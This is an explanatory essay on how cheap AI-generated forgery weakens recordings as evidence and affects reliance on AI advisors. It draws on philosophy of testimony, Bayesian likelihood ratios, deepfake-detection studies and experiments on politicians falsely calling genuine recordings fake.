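# How distrust of recordings affects reliance on AI for facts

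## What recordings do for testimony, and why people might turn to AI

Synthetic media are video, audio or images that AI has generated or altered. The best-known kind is the deepfake, a synthetic recording that shows a person doing or saying something they never did or said. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) collects definitions from the research literature, some of which cover only swapped faces, while others include any convincing AI-made picture or sound. As forgeries improve, a genuine recording becomes weaker evidence, because viewers have to allow for the chance that it is fake.

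People who can no longer settle a dispute by watching a recording need another way to do it, and many now have a chatbot on their phone. An AI advisor is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that a person asks what is true or what to do. It is called an AI checker when the person asks whether a particular claim is true or a particular recording is genuine. Distrust of recordings might lead people to rely more on AI advisors, or it might make them doubt AI and other sources too.

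### Knowing things at second hand

Almost everyone with an opinion about a war, an election or a trial relies on what reporters, officials, witnesses and friends have said about it. Philosophers call all of this testimony, whether or not it was given under oath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists history, science and politics among the things people know mostly through testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, suggests that it may be the only way to gain anything like the breadth of knowledge people think they have.

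In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) considers two people, A and B, and a proposition p. A has looked into the matter and has evidence for p. B has no such evidence, but has good grounds for thinking that A does, and believes p on that basis. Hardwig argues that B's belief is rational. B is epistemically dependent on A, which means that B's belief rests on A's knowledge rather than on evidence B has. His plainest example is a driver who believes a service-station attendant who has checked the oil and says it is fine, without looking at the dipstick himself.

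On this account, B's evidence bears on whether A knows what he is talking about, but it does not strengthen the case for p. Hardwig expects the objection that A's opinion is itself evidence for p, and answers that B's reasons would still depend logically on A's. So a chain of people who each take another's word has to end with someone who has looked into p himself. B can check up on A by asking C, but then B depends on C as well.

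Hardwig did not think people could avoid this, or that they should always try to. He describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained.

Philosophers disagree about how much a hearer needs to know about a speaker before believing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a friend who reliably reports sports scores with a stranger who passes on the same score. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists hold that the hearer may believe the speaker unless something counts against it. On either view, testimony works better when speakers have a reason to tell the truth, and recordings provide one.

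### The backstop

Anyone who asserts something implies that she means it and knows what she is talking about. A person who does this falsely often enough gets a reputation as a liar or an idiot, which gives people a reason to be honest and careful. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2020) argues that recordings strengthen this incentive. They act as a backstop to testimony by correcting it and by deterring people from lying.

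Recordings can correct testimony after the fact, which Rini calls acute correction. For example, a driver tells the insurer that the light was green, and then the other driver's dashcam footage shows that it was red. Rini's main example is Richard Nixon, who denied for months in 1974 that he had known in advance of the Watergate cover-up, while his aides repeated the denial in public. He then handed over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and resigned within weeks.

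Knowing that a recording may exist deters people from giving false testimony. Rini calls this passive regulation and thinks it matters more than correcting false testimony afterwards. A shop assistant who knows that a camera covers the till will describe a quarrel with a customer more carefully, even if nobody ever watches the footage. After Donald Trump fired the FBI director, James Comey, in 2017, Comey alleged that it was retaliation, and Trump tweeted that Comey had better hope there were no tapes of their conversations. No tapes appeared. Rini thinks the threat backfired because it reminded the public that Comey, who must have known about Nixon's taping system, had a strong reason to tell the truth.

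No one knows how much more honest recordings have made people. Rini suspects that false testimony has declined a good deal since recording became widespread, but she offers cases, not measurements. She also limits the claim to public events, because few people expect what they say at home to be recorded.

The backstop depends on recordings being a different sort of evidence from say-so. Rini saw a painting of a Sicilian temple in Berlin and felt that something was off. A photograph later showed that the painter had moved the temple to improve the composition. The painting was only as reliable as the painter, but the photograph put her in roughly the position of someone looking at the ruin. In Hardwig's terms, a recording lets a person who was not there hold some of the evidence herself, so she depends less on whoever is describing the event. If viewers stop treating recordings that way, a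 clip becomes more testimony, only as reliable as whoever supplied it, and they again have to work out whom to believe.

Rini expects the change to come through what she calls backstop crises, in which a damaging recording appears, the person in it says that it is a deepfake, and experts argue for weeks without settling the matter. She imagines Nixon claiming that somebody had synthesised his voice, which would have been absurd in 1974 but no longer is. The guilty can make this claim as well as the innocent, and the benefit of making it falsely is called the liar's dividend. She worries less that people will believe fakes than that they will come to distrust all recordings, and that speakers who no longer fear being exposed by a recording will grow careless with the truth.

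Ordinary testimony survived Photoshop and, long before it, Stalin's retouchers, who cut disgraced comrades out of photographs. Rini argues that faked video poses a new problem because people who doubt a photograph can ask to see video, and nothing comparable exists to back up video. How quickly a fake can be made also matters. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign answered that no camera had captured it, and reporters then found two videos from different angles. The videos were persuasive largely because nobody could have faked two matching ones overnight.

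Other philosophers are unconvinced. *Deepfakes and Democracy* (2025) treats Rini's paper as the most detailed defence of the pessimistic view, and argues against that view. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, doubts that the technology is well suited to producing believable political misinformation, and disputes Rini's account of what happens once everyone has it. People also had reasons to trust the Nixon tape beyond the sound of his voice, because his own recording system made it and he surrendered it himself. Knowing where a recording came from still helps when forgery is easy, so the damage may fall mostly on clips of unknown origin. Rini concedes that her claims about the aftermath are speculative. She was looking perhaps five or ten years ahead, so 2026 is a reasonable time to check them.

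### Relying without trusting

If recordings become weaker evidence and someone asks a chatbot about a disputed clip, that person may rely on the answer without trusting it. Reliance is acting on an advisor's answer or adopting it. Trust is the expectation that a source will be right or honest, and researchers usually measure it by asking people.

Philosophers tend to require more of trust than an expectation that a source will be right or honest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the common view is that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, though philosophers have long disagreed about what that factor is. For Annette Baier, trust can be betrayed, whereas relying on something like an alarm clock can only lead to disappointment. Pettit (2004) likewise groups relying on a person's predictable behaviour with relying on a bridge, a clock or the weather, and does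 not count it as trust. By that standard, it is doubtful whether anyone trusts a chatbot. Survey questions don't capture this distinction, so the weaker sense of trust, as an expectation of being right or honest, fits the data better.

A person can rely on an advisor without trusting it. To rely on something, as the philosopher Richard Holton put it, is to plan on its happening, and a person can do that with doubts. For example, a man might receive a shocking video of a local politician and ask a chatbot whether it is real, even though he has caught the chatbot in mistakes before and would not bet money on its answer. If it replies that the video is probably fake, he might rely on that answer and decide not to forward the video, since he loses little by keeping quiet.

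Many people seem to be in his position. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 US adults, found that 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about, while 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. At least 30% of adults had therefore used AI for research without trusting it that far. This is only a rough guide to reliance, because people can look something up without acting on the answer. Growth in use doesn't by itself show growing trust either. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 US adults in the summer of 2026, 72% had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, but confidence in AI had barely moved from 46%.

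### Towards AI, away from it, or neither

The substitution hypothesis is that people who lose trust in media turn to AI instead. They still want to know what happened, and a machine may look impartial to someone who thinks journalists take sides. If this is right, the people who trust the news least should consult AI most and accept more of its answers. In an experiment, people whose trust in recordings or reporting has been lowered should also be more likely than a control group to consult an AI advisor.

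The spillover hypothesis is that distrust of media spreads to AI because AI made the fakes. Someone who has just learned that software can forge a senator's voice may be reluctant to ask software whether the senator really said something. If the hypothesis is right, people who trust news less should also trust AI less, and an experiment that lowers trust in news should also lower trust in AI.

People can rely on AI more while trusting it less. After seeing a run of deepfakes, someone might think worse of AI (spillover) and still consult it more often because she has nothing better (substitution). A study that measured only her attitudes or only her queries would miss one of these effects. Correlations can also mislead because some people distrust nearly everything. Enough of them in a sample will make trust in news and trust in AI look connected even if neither affects the other.

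People may also stop checking. Rini describes a kind of learned helplessness, in which obvious rubbish fills every channel until people give up assessing information critically and believe whatever fits their existing views. Easy forgery contributes to this, because a propagandist can produce conflicting videos of the same event without needing anyone to believe a particular one. If this were happening, people would check less, with or without AI, and their beliefs would follow political loyalty more closely than evidence.

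A case from Sudan shows how hard it is to recognise the helplessness Rini describes. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that a public figure named Ardol tweeted that some footage was AI-generated, and that investigations proved it authentic. Some people who replied went by Ardol's reputation, and one wrote that his true nature was old news and the recording was not the only issue. A speaker's record is a fair thing to weigh, and those who disbelieved Ardol because of who he was were right, although their replies can look indifferent to the evidence. They would be helpless in Rini's sense only if no evidence about the footage could have changed their minds, and a comment thread cannot show whether that was true.

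### Trust in recordings, in news and in AI

"Collapsing trust" can refer to a fall in any of three kinds of trust. Trust in recordings is how far a person takes video or audio as proof of what happened. Trust in news organisations, or in an AI advisor, is how far a person expects them to be right and honest. These three can change independently. Someone who thinks every newspaper in the country is corrupt may for that reason believe only raw footage. Someone else may doubt any clip that reaches him through a group chat, but believe it once his usual broadcaster has run it.

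Most of the data concern news and AI. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and reports that trust in news is at its lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. In its account of the same survey, *2026 Digital News Report* (2026), the Serbian journalists' association NUNS reports that 37% trust news overall and 20% trust answers from AI chatbots, but neither figure is about recordings.

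When pollsters ask about recordings, they tend to ask people how good they are at spotting fakes. Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* (2025) reports that about 71% of US adults were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise an AI-generated video. Quinnipiac University asked a similar question about video and other recordings four months later and got 56%. Yet Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) reports a survey of 1,500 adults in five countries by the security company Malwarebytes, in which 85% said that they could no longer tell real content from AI-generated content. Differences in wording and in the countries surveyed probably explain much of the gap. Self-rated skill is also a poor measure of trust in recordings, because people may suspect every clip they see even if they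 are confident of spotting fakes, or believe the next one even if they admit that they cannot tell.

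## How much a recording proves when forgery is cheap

A video of a minister taking a bribe is strong evidence of bribery only if such a video would be unlikely to exist without the bribe. The philosopher Don Fallis builds on this idea in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) to argue that videos carry less information once deepfakes are around.

Fallis takes his definition of information from another philosopher, Brian Skyrms. A signal R carries the information that S if R is more probable when S is true than when S is false. Fallis's example, which Cavedon-Taylor retells in *Deepfakes*, is the coral snake, whose red, yellow and black stripes are a sign of venom. Some king snakes have similar stripes but no venom. If king snakes become more common, the stripes become a weaker sign of venom, even though coral snakes are just as venomous.

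In Northeastern Global News' *How one philosopher is thinking about the problem of deepfakes*, Fallis says that besides fooling people, deepfakes may lead them to doubt genuine videos and so miss out on true beliefs. Even someone who believes a genuine video, he says, may not have enough justification to know what it shows.

### The arithmetic

The likelihood ratio turns Skyrms's comparison into a number. It is the probability of getting the recording if the event happened, divided by the probability of getting it if the event did not happen. Bayes' rule then says how far the recording should move a viewer:

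posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gave the event before the recording appeared, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterwards.

Suppose a woman has heard a rumour that a minister insulted voters at a private dinner, and thinks there is a 20% chance it is true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then a clip of the insult appears online. If the minister did say it, there was perhaps a 10% chance that a clip would surface. If he did not, somebody would have had to fake it, and when forgery is difficult the chance of that might be 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100. Multiplying her original odds by 100 gives 25 to 1, so she should now be about 96% sure the rumour is true.

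If forgery becomes cheap, the chance that somebody would fake the clip might rise to 2.5%. The ratio then falls to 4, the posterior odds are even, and she should be only 50% sure, even if the clip itself is exactly the same. If a fake were as likely to appear as a genuine clip, the ratio would be 1 and she should stay at 20%.

Easy forgery does the most damage to surprising recordings. If she had given the rumour only a 1% chance, a ratio of 100 would still have brought her to about 50%, but a ratio of 4 would have brought her to only 4%. Rini's Nixon tape was a surprising recording of this kind, and it mattered because it proved something that many people would not otherwise have accepted.

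More footage helps if it comes from people who have nothing to do with each other. Two independent clips, each with a ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 16 and would take her from 20% to 80%. But a forger who can make one clip can probably make a second from another angle, so she would need some reason to think the sources are separate.

### Who supplies it, and why

The 2.5% in the example is a guess that depends as much on whether anyone wants to fake the minister's face and voice as on whether software lets them do it.

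Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, asks when fakes stop people from gaining knowledge from genuine material. The number of fakes can't be the only factor. He imagines a genuine video of a politician using a slur, which comes out just as the politician's opponents are about to fake one. They drop the plan, so no fake exists, but viewers could very easily have been fooled. The ability to make fakes can't be enough either, since everyone is able to lie and people still learn from what others tell them.

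Harris argues that how much a recording proves depends on how likely convincing fakes are to turn up, which depends largely on whether people have both the ability and the motive to make them. A buyer has reason to be warier than usual on a used-car lot, where the sellers have something to gain from lying. Likewise, the same software can fake a video of a politician using a slur or uttering a platitude, but hardly anyone has a reason to fake the platitude. Even if the two videos looked equally realistic, the one with the slur would have the lower likelihood ratio.

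On this view, the cost of faking a recording matters because it affects who will bother to do it. Film studios could fake footage long before deepfakes, but the expense put most people off. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) similarly presents Fallis as arguing that people trust video partly because it has been slow and expensive to fake.

The viewer of the minister's clip should therefore ask where it came from. If a rival campaign released it two days before an election, she might put the ratio at 2, which would raise her confidence from 20% to 33%. If it came from a named guest who would face a lawsuit for faking it, she might put the ratio at 50, which would raise her confidence to 93%. These figures are invented, but the difference between them depends on who released the clip, not on how good the software is.

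### The history of faked photographs

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that recordings never had the kind of authority that deepfakes are supposed to destroy. He mainly argues against Rini, whose backstop argument depends on recordings being different in kind from testimony. Habgood-Coote thinks that people who learn from a recording have always relied on others, though not on any one person. Just as someone who reads a thermometer relies on whoever designed, built and maintained it, someone who believes a news photograph relies on a practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures. That practice works because it has norms and photographers who break them get into trouble.

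He supports this with a history of faking nearly as long as that of photography. After the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked in 1869, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 Eugène Appert sold montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune, made by photographing actors and replacing their heads with those of real communards. A historian in the 1930s still took them for real photographs of staged events. Some footage of naval battles in the 1898 Spanish-American War showed toy boats.

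News photography recovered without any new technology for catching fakes. In the 1880s American journalists often invented details to add colour to their stories, and newspapers routinely touched up their pictures. By the late 1890s reporters had begun to think of themselves as professionals who stuck to facts, and "fake", once a neutral name for a technique, had become an insult. News photographers later adopted the same standard. Habgood-Coote suggests that people could treat deepfakes the same way, by making it shameful to pass them off as real.

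Habgood-Coote mentions Fallis mainly for contrast. On Fallis's account, videos go from carrying a lot of information to carrying less. Habgood-Coote calls this a "merely quantitative change" and sees it as no reason to think that people are losing touch with a common reality.

Fallis's central claim still holds. A recording's likelihood ratio falls when fakes become more likely, whether recordings got their authority from optics or from professional norms, and Habgood-Coote accepts that deceptive deepfakes lower the standing of beliefs based on video. Calling the change "merely" quantitative also understates it, because going from 96% to 50% means going from near certainty that the minister insulted voters to having no idea.

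Habgood-Coote's reply is a stronger objection to the idea that video as a whole has become less informative. If the authority of recordings comes from the practices behind them, no single likelihood ratio applies to all video. A picture from a press photographer who would lose her job for faking it is about as informative as before. The decline is mainly in clips from sources such as anonymous accounts, which face no such penalty.

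Some of his reassurance is out of date. In 2023 he could say that most deepfakes were obviously bad, and that a good one required many images, a powerful computer and knowledge of the software's quirks. People can now generate a realistic short clip by typing a description. The history he cites is also less comforting than it looks, because American newspapers took decades to stop faking pictures, even though they were businesses with reputations to protect. It is harder to see how millions of strangers with phones would adopt a professional norm.

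The philosophers Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga reply to Fallis more directly in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022). They agree that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but doubt that the threat is serious. They point out that animal signals can stay reliable even though some animals fake them, because faking takes too much effort or because other animals punish cheats. They thought the effort required still protected video in 2022, when a convincing deepfake took skill, time and plenty of footage of the target, but said this protection might fail if fake images became as easy to make as real ones. Fake short clips of ordinary scenes are now more or less as easy to make as real ones.

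Their other arguments don't depend on how much forgery costs. One is that fakes need genuine videos to be fairly reliable, since nobody gains by imitating something that everyone ignores. This should stop some forgers from making too many fakes, but not those who want people to doubt the news, and Cavedon-Taylor reports that Fallis has such forgers in mind. Atencia-Linares and Artiga also argue that it can be rational to go on trusting video even if most of it is fake, provided that mistakes do little harm. If the fakes are mostly funny cats, a viewer loses little by believing them, but mistakes about a minister do more harm. Low stakes are a good reason to act as if a clip is genuine, but they don't make it any more likely to be genuine.

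### What viewers can see for themselves

Easy forgery would matter little if people could spot fakes unaided. A few years ago they were fairly good at it, at least with politicians they knew. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, using real and fabricated speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In one experiment, 501 people judged speeches in different formats, knowing that half were fake. The speaker's voice and manner helped them much more than the words did. They were right 57% of the time with a transcript, 64% with silent video, 81% with sound alone and 86% with video and sound.

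Another of the experiments used better fakes, made with the best methods of 2023, and the 302 participants were not told how many to expect. They recognised 86% of the real videos. They caught 83% of the deepfakes in which an actor imitated the president's voice, but only 72% of those in which software had generated the voice.

An earlier experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger (2021) used six political deepfakes and nine unaltered videos. According to Groh and colleagues, people told true from false about equally well in video, audio and text. Groh and colleagues showed 12 of these videos to their own participants, who recognised 85% of the real ones and 83% of the deepfakes. Participants may have recognised the fakes from their content, since some of the clips were satirical or openly discussed synthetic media.

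Both teams tested older fakes, in which a famous person appears to say something they never said. Current generators can produce a whole scene with nobody famous in it. The best recent measurement is in *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of 973 US adults tested in November 2025. The researchers generated clips of everyday scenes with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney, and matched each one with real footage of the same topic. Each participant watched nine AI-generated and nine real clips, all without sound, and never saw both versions of a topic. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 63.5% of the real clips and 61.5% of the AI-generated ones.

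Some of the difference between this result and the 86% that Groh and colleagues found for video with sound must come from the missing sound, since their participants managed only 64% on silent video. Some must also come from the absence of a familiar face, so the comparison doesn't show that better fakes have made people far worse at spotting them. Sora 2 and Veo 3 can generate sound too, so the silent test may overstate or understate how convincing their videos are, depending on how good that sound is.

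Other recent studies give similar results. In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Karim and Kim showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them AI-generated, and let them replay each clip as often as they liked. According to Xue and colleagues, accuracy was about 60% overall but only 43% on clips generated from a written description, which means people usually took those clips for real. The study used only six clips of that kind.

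*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) is closer to the cases that matter for news. Three reviewers judged each of its 1,812 real videos and 16,038 generated ones from nine sources, and they could answer "uncertain". They were right in 60.3% of judgments on generated videos, with large differences between generators, and in 71.9% of judgments on real ones. They mistook real footage for generated footage 22.8% of the time, so a public that judged crisis videos by eye would reject a good deal of real footage.

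All these participants knew that they were looking for fakes. Someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't, and probably does worse.

A viewer's impression that a clip looks real is also evidence. Xue and colleagues' participants judged 63.5% of real clips and 38.5% of AI-generated ones to be real. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.65. The same calculation for Groh and colleagues' better fakes gives about 3 for those with software voices and 5 for those with voice actors. The table shows, for each level of viewer skill, how likely a clip is to be real when the viewer judges that it looks real.

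| Share of fakes among the clips she sees | Everyday scenes, silent (Xue and colleagues) | Politicians, software voice (Groh and colleagues) | Politicians, voice actor (Groh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| 50% | 62% | 75% | 83% |
| 90% | 15% | 25% | 36% |

The values differ much more between rows than between columns, so where a viewer gets her clips matters more than how carefully she examines them. Applying one ratio to all three rows assumes that people's skill at spotting fakes stays about the same as fakes become more common. Groh and colleagues found something close to that when they varied the share of fabricated speeches between 20% and 80%.

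A viewer's confidence is also a poor guide to how well she judges clips. The worst quarter of Xue and colleagues' participants got 45% of the clips right and were on average 62% certain of their answers. The best quarter got 82% right and were 67% certain. Part of the gap in accuracy is luck, because 18 clips are too few to measure a person's skill well. If all the participants had been equally good, their scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual figure was 14, so some people probably are better at this than others.

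### With and without a source

Suppose the viewer who gave the minister's clip a 50% chance of being real now watches it closely. If she is about as good at telling real clips from fake ones as Xue and colleagues' participants, she should raise her estimate to 62% if it looks real to her, or lower it to 37% if it looks fake. Neither figure is a good reason to share the clip or change her vote.

An unsourced clip of something that people have a motive to fake is therefore best treated as a tip, a reason to find out who posted it first, whether anyone else filmed the same thing, and whether the minister was at the dinner. A clip deserves more belief if it shows something nobody would bother to fake, and less if it shows exactly what one side was hoping for. Ignoring unsourced clips altogether would be a mistake, since a ratio of 4 is still evidence and some true stories begin with an anonymous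 video.

When a known outlet vouches for the clip, the viewer gets new evidence. Suppose the outlet would publish 60% of the genuine clips of this sort that it received, but only 3% of the fakes. Its decision to publish then has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises her confidence that the clip is genuine from 50% to 95%, almost as high as it would have been when forgery was difficult. The outlet's staff probably can't see much more in the pixels than she can, but they can call the guest who filmed it, compare the room with other pictures of it and ask for the original file. An AI checker's verdict would count in the same way, with a likelihood ratio that depends on how often it passes fakes.

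Harris makes a similar point about what he calls channels, such as a television station or a particular account. Parents who have heard stories of poisoned Halloween sweets can still let their children visit houses they trust. He adds that people who keep to trusted channels will miss some truths that appear only elsewhere.

An outlet makes a clip more credible mainly by vouching for it. A broadcaster that shows footage "circulating on social media" without checking it adds very little. A genuine recording can also have a false caption, so an outlet that vouches only for the file has not confirmed when or where it was filmed.

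Most of the viewer's confidence now rests on the outlet. In Hardwig's terms, she depends on its staff, and her evidence is largely evidence about them. Suppose someone who distrusts the outlet thinks it would publish 30% of the fakes it received that suited its politics. For him, its decision to publish has a likelihood ratio of only 2, which should raise his confidence from 50% to 67%. He may be quite wrong about the outlet, but he is reasoning correctly from what he believes about it.

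## False claims that a genuine recording is fake

A minister who appears in a leaked clip can say that somebody faked it, and viewers can weigh his denial along with the other evidence. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for what he gains if he is lying.

Chesney and Citron describe two ways in which deepfakes help people deny the truth. A liar can produce altered footage that seems to contradict the accusation, such as a synthetic video of an accused minister giving a speech in another city on the night in question. They consider this risky because someone may expose the forgery, but less so where no journalists are involved and nobody else has the technical skill to detect it. The liar can also call the genuine recording a deepfake, which takes no technology, only an audience that has heard of deepfakes. This benefit to liars, known as the "liar's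 dividend", therefore grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so campaigns to warn people about them can increase it.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) distinguishes two ways a politician can claim that genuine evidence is fake. The first, informational uncertainty, aims to make people doubt the evidence without having to convince them of another account. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. The second, oppositional rallying, appeals to supporters' loyalty by giving them an enemy to unite against. In the same year, an American mayor, Jim Fouts, faced tapes of himself making derogatory comments about women and Black people. He called the tapes phony and accused his opponents of releasing them to hijack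 a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Experts had backed the evidence in both cases.

### Cases since 2025

On 1 September 2025 an Instagram account posted a video of someone throwing a black bag out of an upper window of the White House. An official told *Time* that a contractor had been doing regular maintenance while the president was away. Hours later, Donald Trump told reporters that the video was probably AI-generated, saying the windows are armoured and don't open (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). The Associated Press story *Trump says video showing items thrown from White House is AI* (iNFOnews.ca, 2025) quotes the digital forensics expert Hany Farid, who thought the building and its flags looked consistent.

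Little was at stake, and Trump may have believed what he said, since Michelle Obama had also said in 2015 that the windows didn't open. But he then told reporters that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI". The Star's *Fake news?* (2025) treats the remark as an endorsement of the liar's dividend.

Ardol's tweet in Sudan is a clearer example, since the footage he dismissed was authentic. Other cases are harder to classify. On the day of Trump's remark, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, disputed a video that Trump had shared of a US strike on a boat allegedly carrying drugs. NewsNation's *Venezuelan official questions validity of recent US strike, citing AI* reports that he said several elements suggested AI had generated it. He had ordinary reasons to doubt a video released by a hostile government, so he may have been sincere even if he was wrong.

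In wartime, governments and their supporters also claim that genuine recordings are fake. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US foreign-policy think tank, describes all sides in the war on Iran as exploiting public doubt. It argues that American and Israeli denials of civilian casualties contributed to an information environment already full of AI material. Iran's government had encouraged disbelief for decades. A video from protests before the war showed a demonstrator sitting in the street as armed police advanced on him. According to the website Metodo Viral, *The New York Times* confirmed the video and footage existed from several angles, but pro-government voices still dismissed it.

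None of these cases shows whether the false claim worked, because nobody knows what the audience would have thought without it. Finding out requires an experiment in which researchers randomly choose who hears the claim.

### Experiments with American voters

Schiff and colleagues ran five such experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 US adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some participants then saw a response from the politician, which the researchers had written. In the version based on uncertainty, the politician said that the story was false and that it is hard to know what is true these days. In the version based on loyalty, he blamed his opponents. A control group saw no response, as if he had kept quiet.

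Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. In two experiments, some read a transcript of the remark and others watched the clip. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more support the politician received in those two experiments than when he stayed silent. One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a participant's answer and the average. Political psychologists tend to consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

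| The politician's claim | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

Both claims helped the politician when the scandal was reported in text. In February 2021, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who read either claim. When Schiff and colleagues combined all four experiments that compared the claims with silence, the gains for text were 0.17 for the appeal to uncertainty and 0.21 for the appeal to loyalty.

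The researchers expected a politician who blamed his opponents to gain support mainly within his own party. Blaming them raised support by 0.28 among people who shared his party, but also by 0.17 among people from the other party. On average, those from the other party moved from strongly disagreeing that they would support him to disagreeing.

Only one of the four tests with video found a gain. Schiff and colleagues suggest several reasons why blaming opponents worked on video in 2022 but not in 2021. The share of people who had not heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. The later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and it recruited participants from a different survey platform.

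Schiff and colleagues found no clear gain against video, but they did not rule one out. In their supporting material, which gives results for November 2022 without the question about donating, the appeal to uncertainty gained 0.06 against video. The margin of error was about 0.10 either way, so the true effect could range from slightly negative to nearly as large as the effect for text. The comparison between text and video is also not quite fair. Participants who read the transcript saw the politician deny a story, whereas those who watched the clip saw him say that somebody had built a deepfake of him, which is a bigger claim.

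### Denials, apologies and fact-checks

A politician might gain as much from a flat denial as from appealing to uncertainty by talking about an age of misinformation. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues compared these two responses and an apology, all in reply to written reports. The appeal to uncertainty did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but better than the flat denial by only 0.06, which could easily be chance. Schiff and colleagues note, however, that talk of misinformation could also have made flat denials more believable than they used to be.

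Officials still deny what a recording shows without claiming that it is fake. Poynter, a US journalism institute, describes how Trump repeatedly confused Greenland with Iceland on camera and his press secretary told a reporter that he hadn't. Poynter discusses this as part of the liar's dividend, but her reported answer only contradicted what the camera had recorded.

It is less clear that these claims work by changing what people believe. In three of the experiments, they had no significant effect on belief in the scandal. Schiff and colleagues suspected that their question was ambiguous, because people who said they believed "the story" might have meant the politician's version of it. In the last experiment, they quoted the remark and asked whether the politician had really made it. In the control group, 44% thought he had, compared with 36% of those who read the appeal to uncertainty and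 35% of those who read the attack on opponents. This question is better, so these denials probably do create some doubt about what happened. But supporters may also welcome a politician who stands up to the press, whether or not they believe him.

Chesney and Citron feared that such lies would reduce trust in general. Schiff and colleagues found that a single claim made no significant difference to trust in the media compared with silence, for either text or video. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the appeal to uncertainty than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right. Only 23% to 33% of the control groups trusted the media, which left limited room for trust to fall. The experiments also didn't test the effect of hearing such claims week after week, as the followers of some politicians do.

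A fact-check seemed to cancel the benefit. In one of the 2021 experiments, some participants read the politician's claim followed by a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation that had found evidence he made the comments as reported. The claim alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations. With the fact-check added, support was 0.01 standard deviations lower than when he stayed silent.

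The gain in that experiment was unusually small, and barely distinguishable from zero even without a fact-check. The difference of 0.09 between the two groups is only about twice its likely sampling error, so the evidence that the fact-check worked is fairly weak. That evidence also covers only written reports. Participants saw the correction immediately after the lie, and the politicians involved were no longer active in politics. Fewer than 2% clicked on further material about spotting fakes at the end of the survey, so few people may seek out a correction themselves.

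### A larger effect, with video

The most direct evidence that calling a genuine video a deepfake can work comes from a German study, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026). The researchers recruited German-speaking participants online in early 2024 and analysed the answers of 182. Each participant watched a genuine clip of an American politician slurring their words, either Dade Phelan, then speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a state representative in Connecticut. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read one of two responses the researchers had written for the politician. Half read a statement calling the video a deepfake, and half read an apology.

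On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the politicians' leadership ability at about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. That difference is nearly one standard deviation, several times as large as any that Schiff and colleagues found. The claim also made people more suspicious that the video had been technically manipulated. On another seven-point scale, where 4 meant undecided, their average rating for Phelan's video was 5.2 after the claim and 4.1 after the apology. For Comey's, the ratings were 4.1 and 3.3. Even after reading Phelan's apology, the average participant was undecided about whether his video was real.

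Trust in media was about 0.1 standard deviations lower after the deepfake claim. This difference was not significant, but it is close to the 0.12 that Schiff and colleagues found when they compared such a claim with an apology. The German experiment had 182 people and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or more, so its null result doesn't conflict with theirs. People who thought the video was manipulated did trust the media less, but this correlation may exist because distrustful people were quicker to suspect the video.

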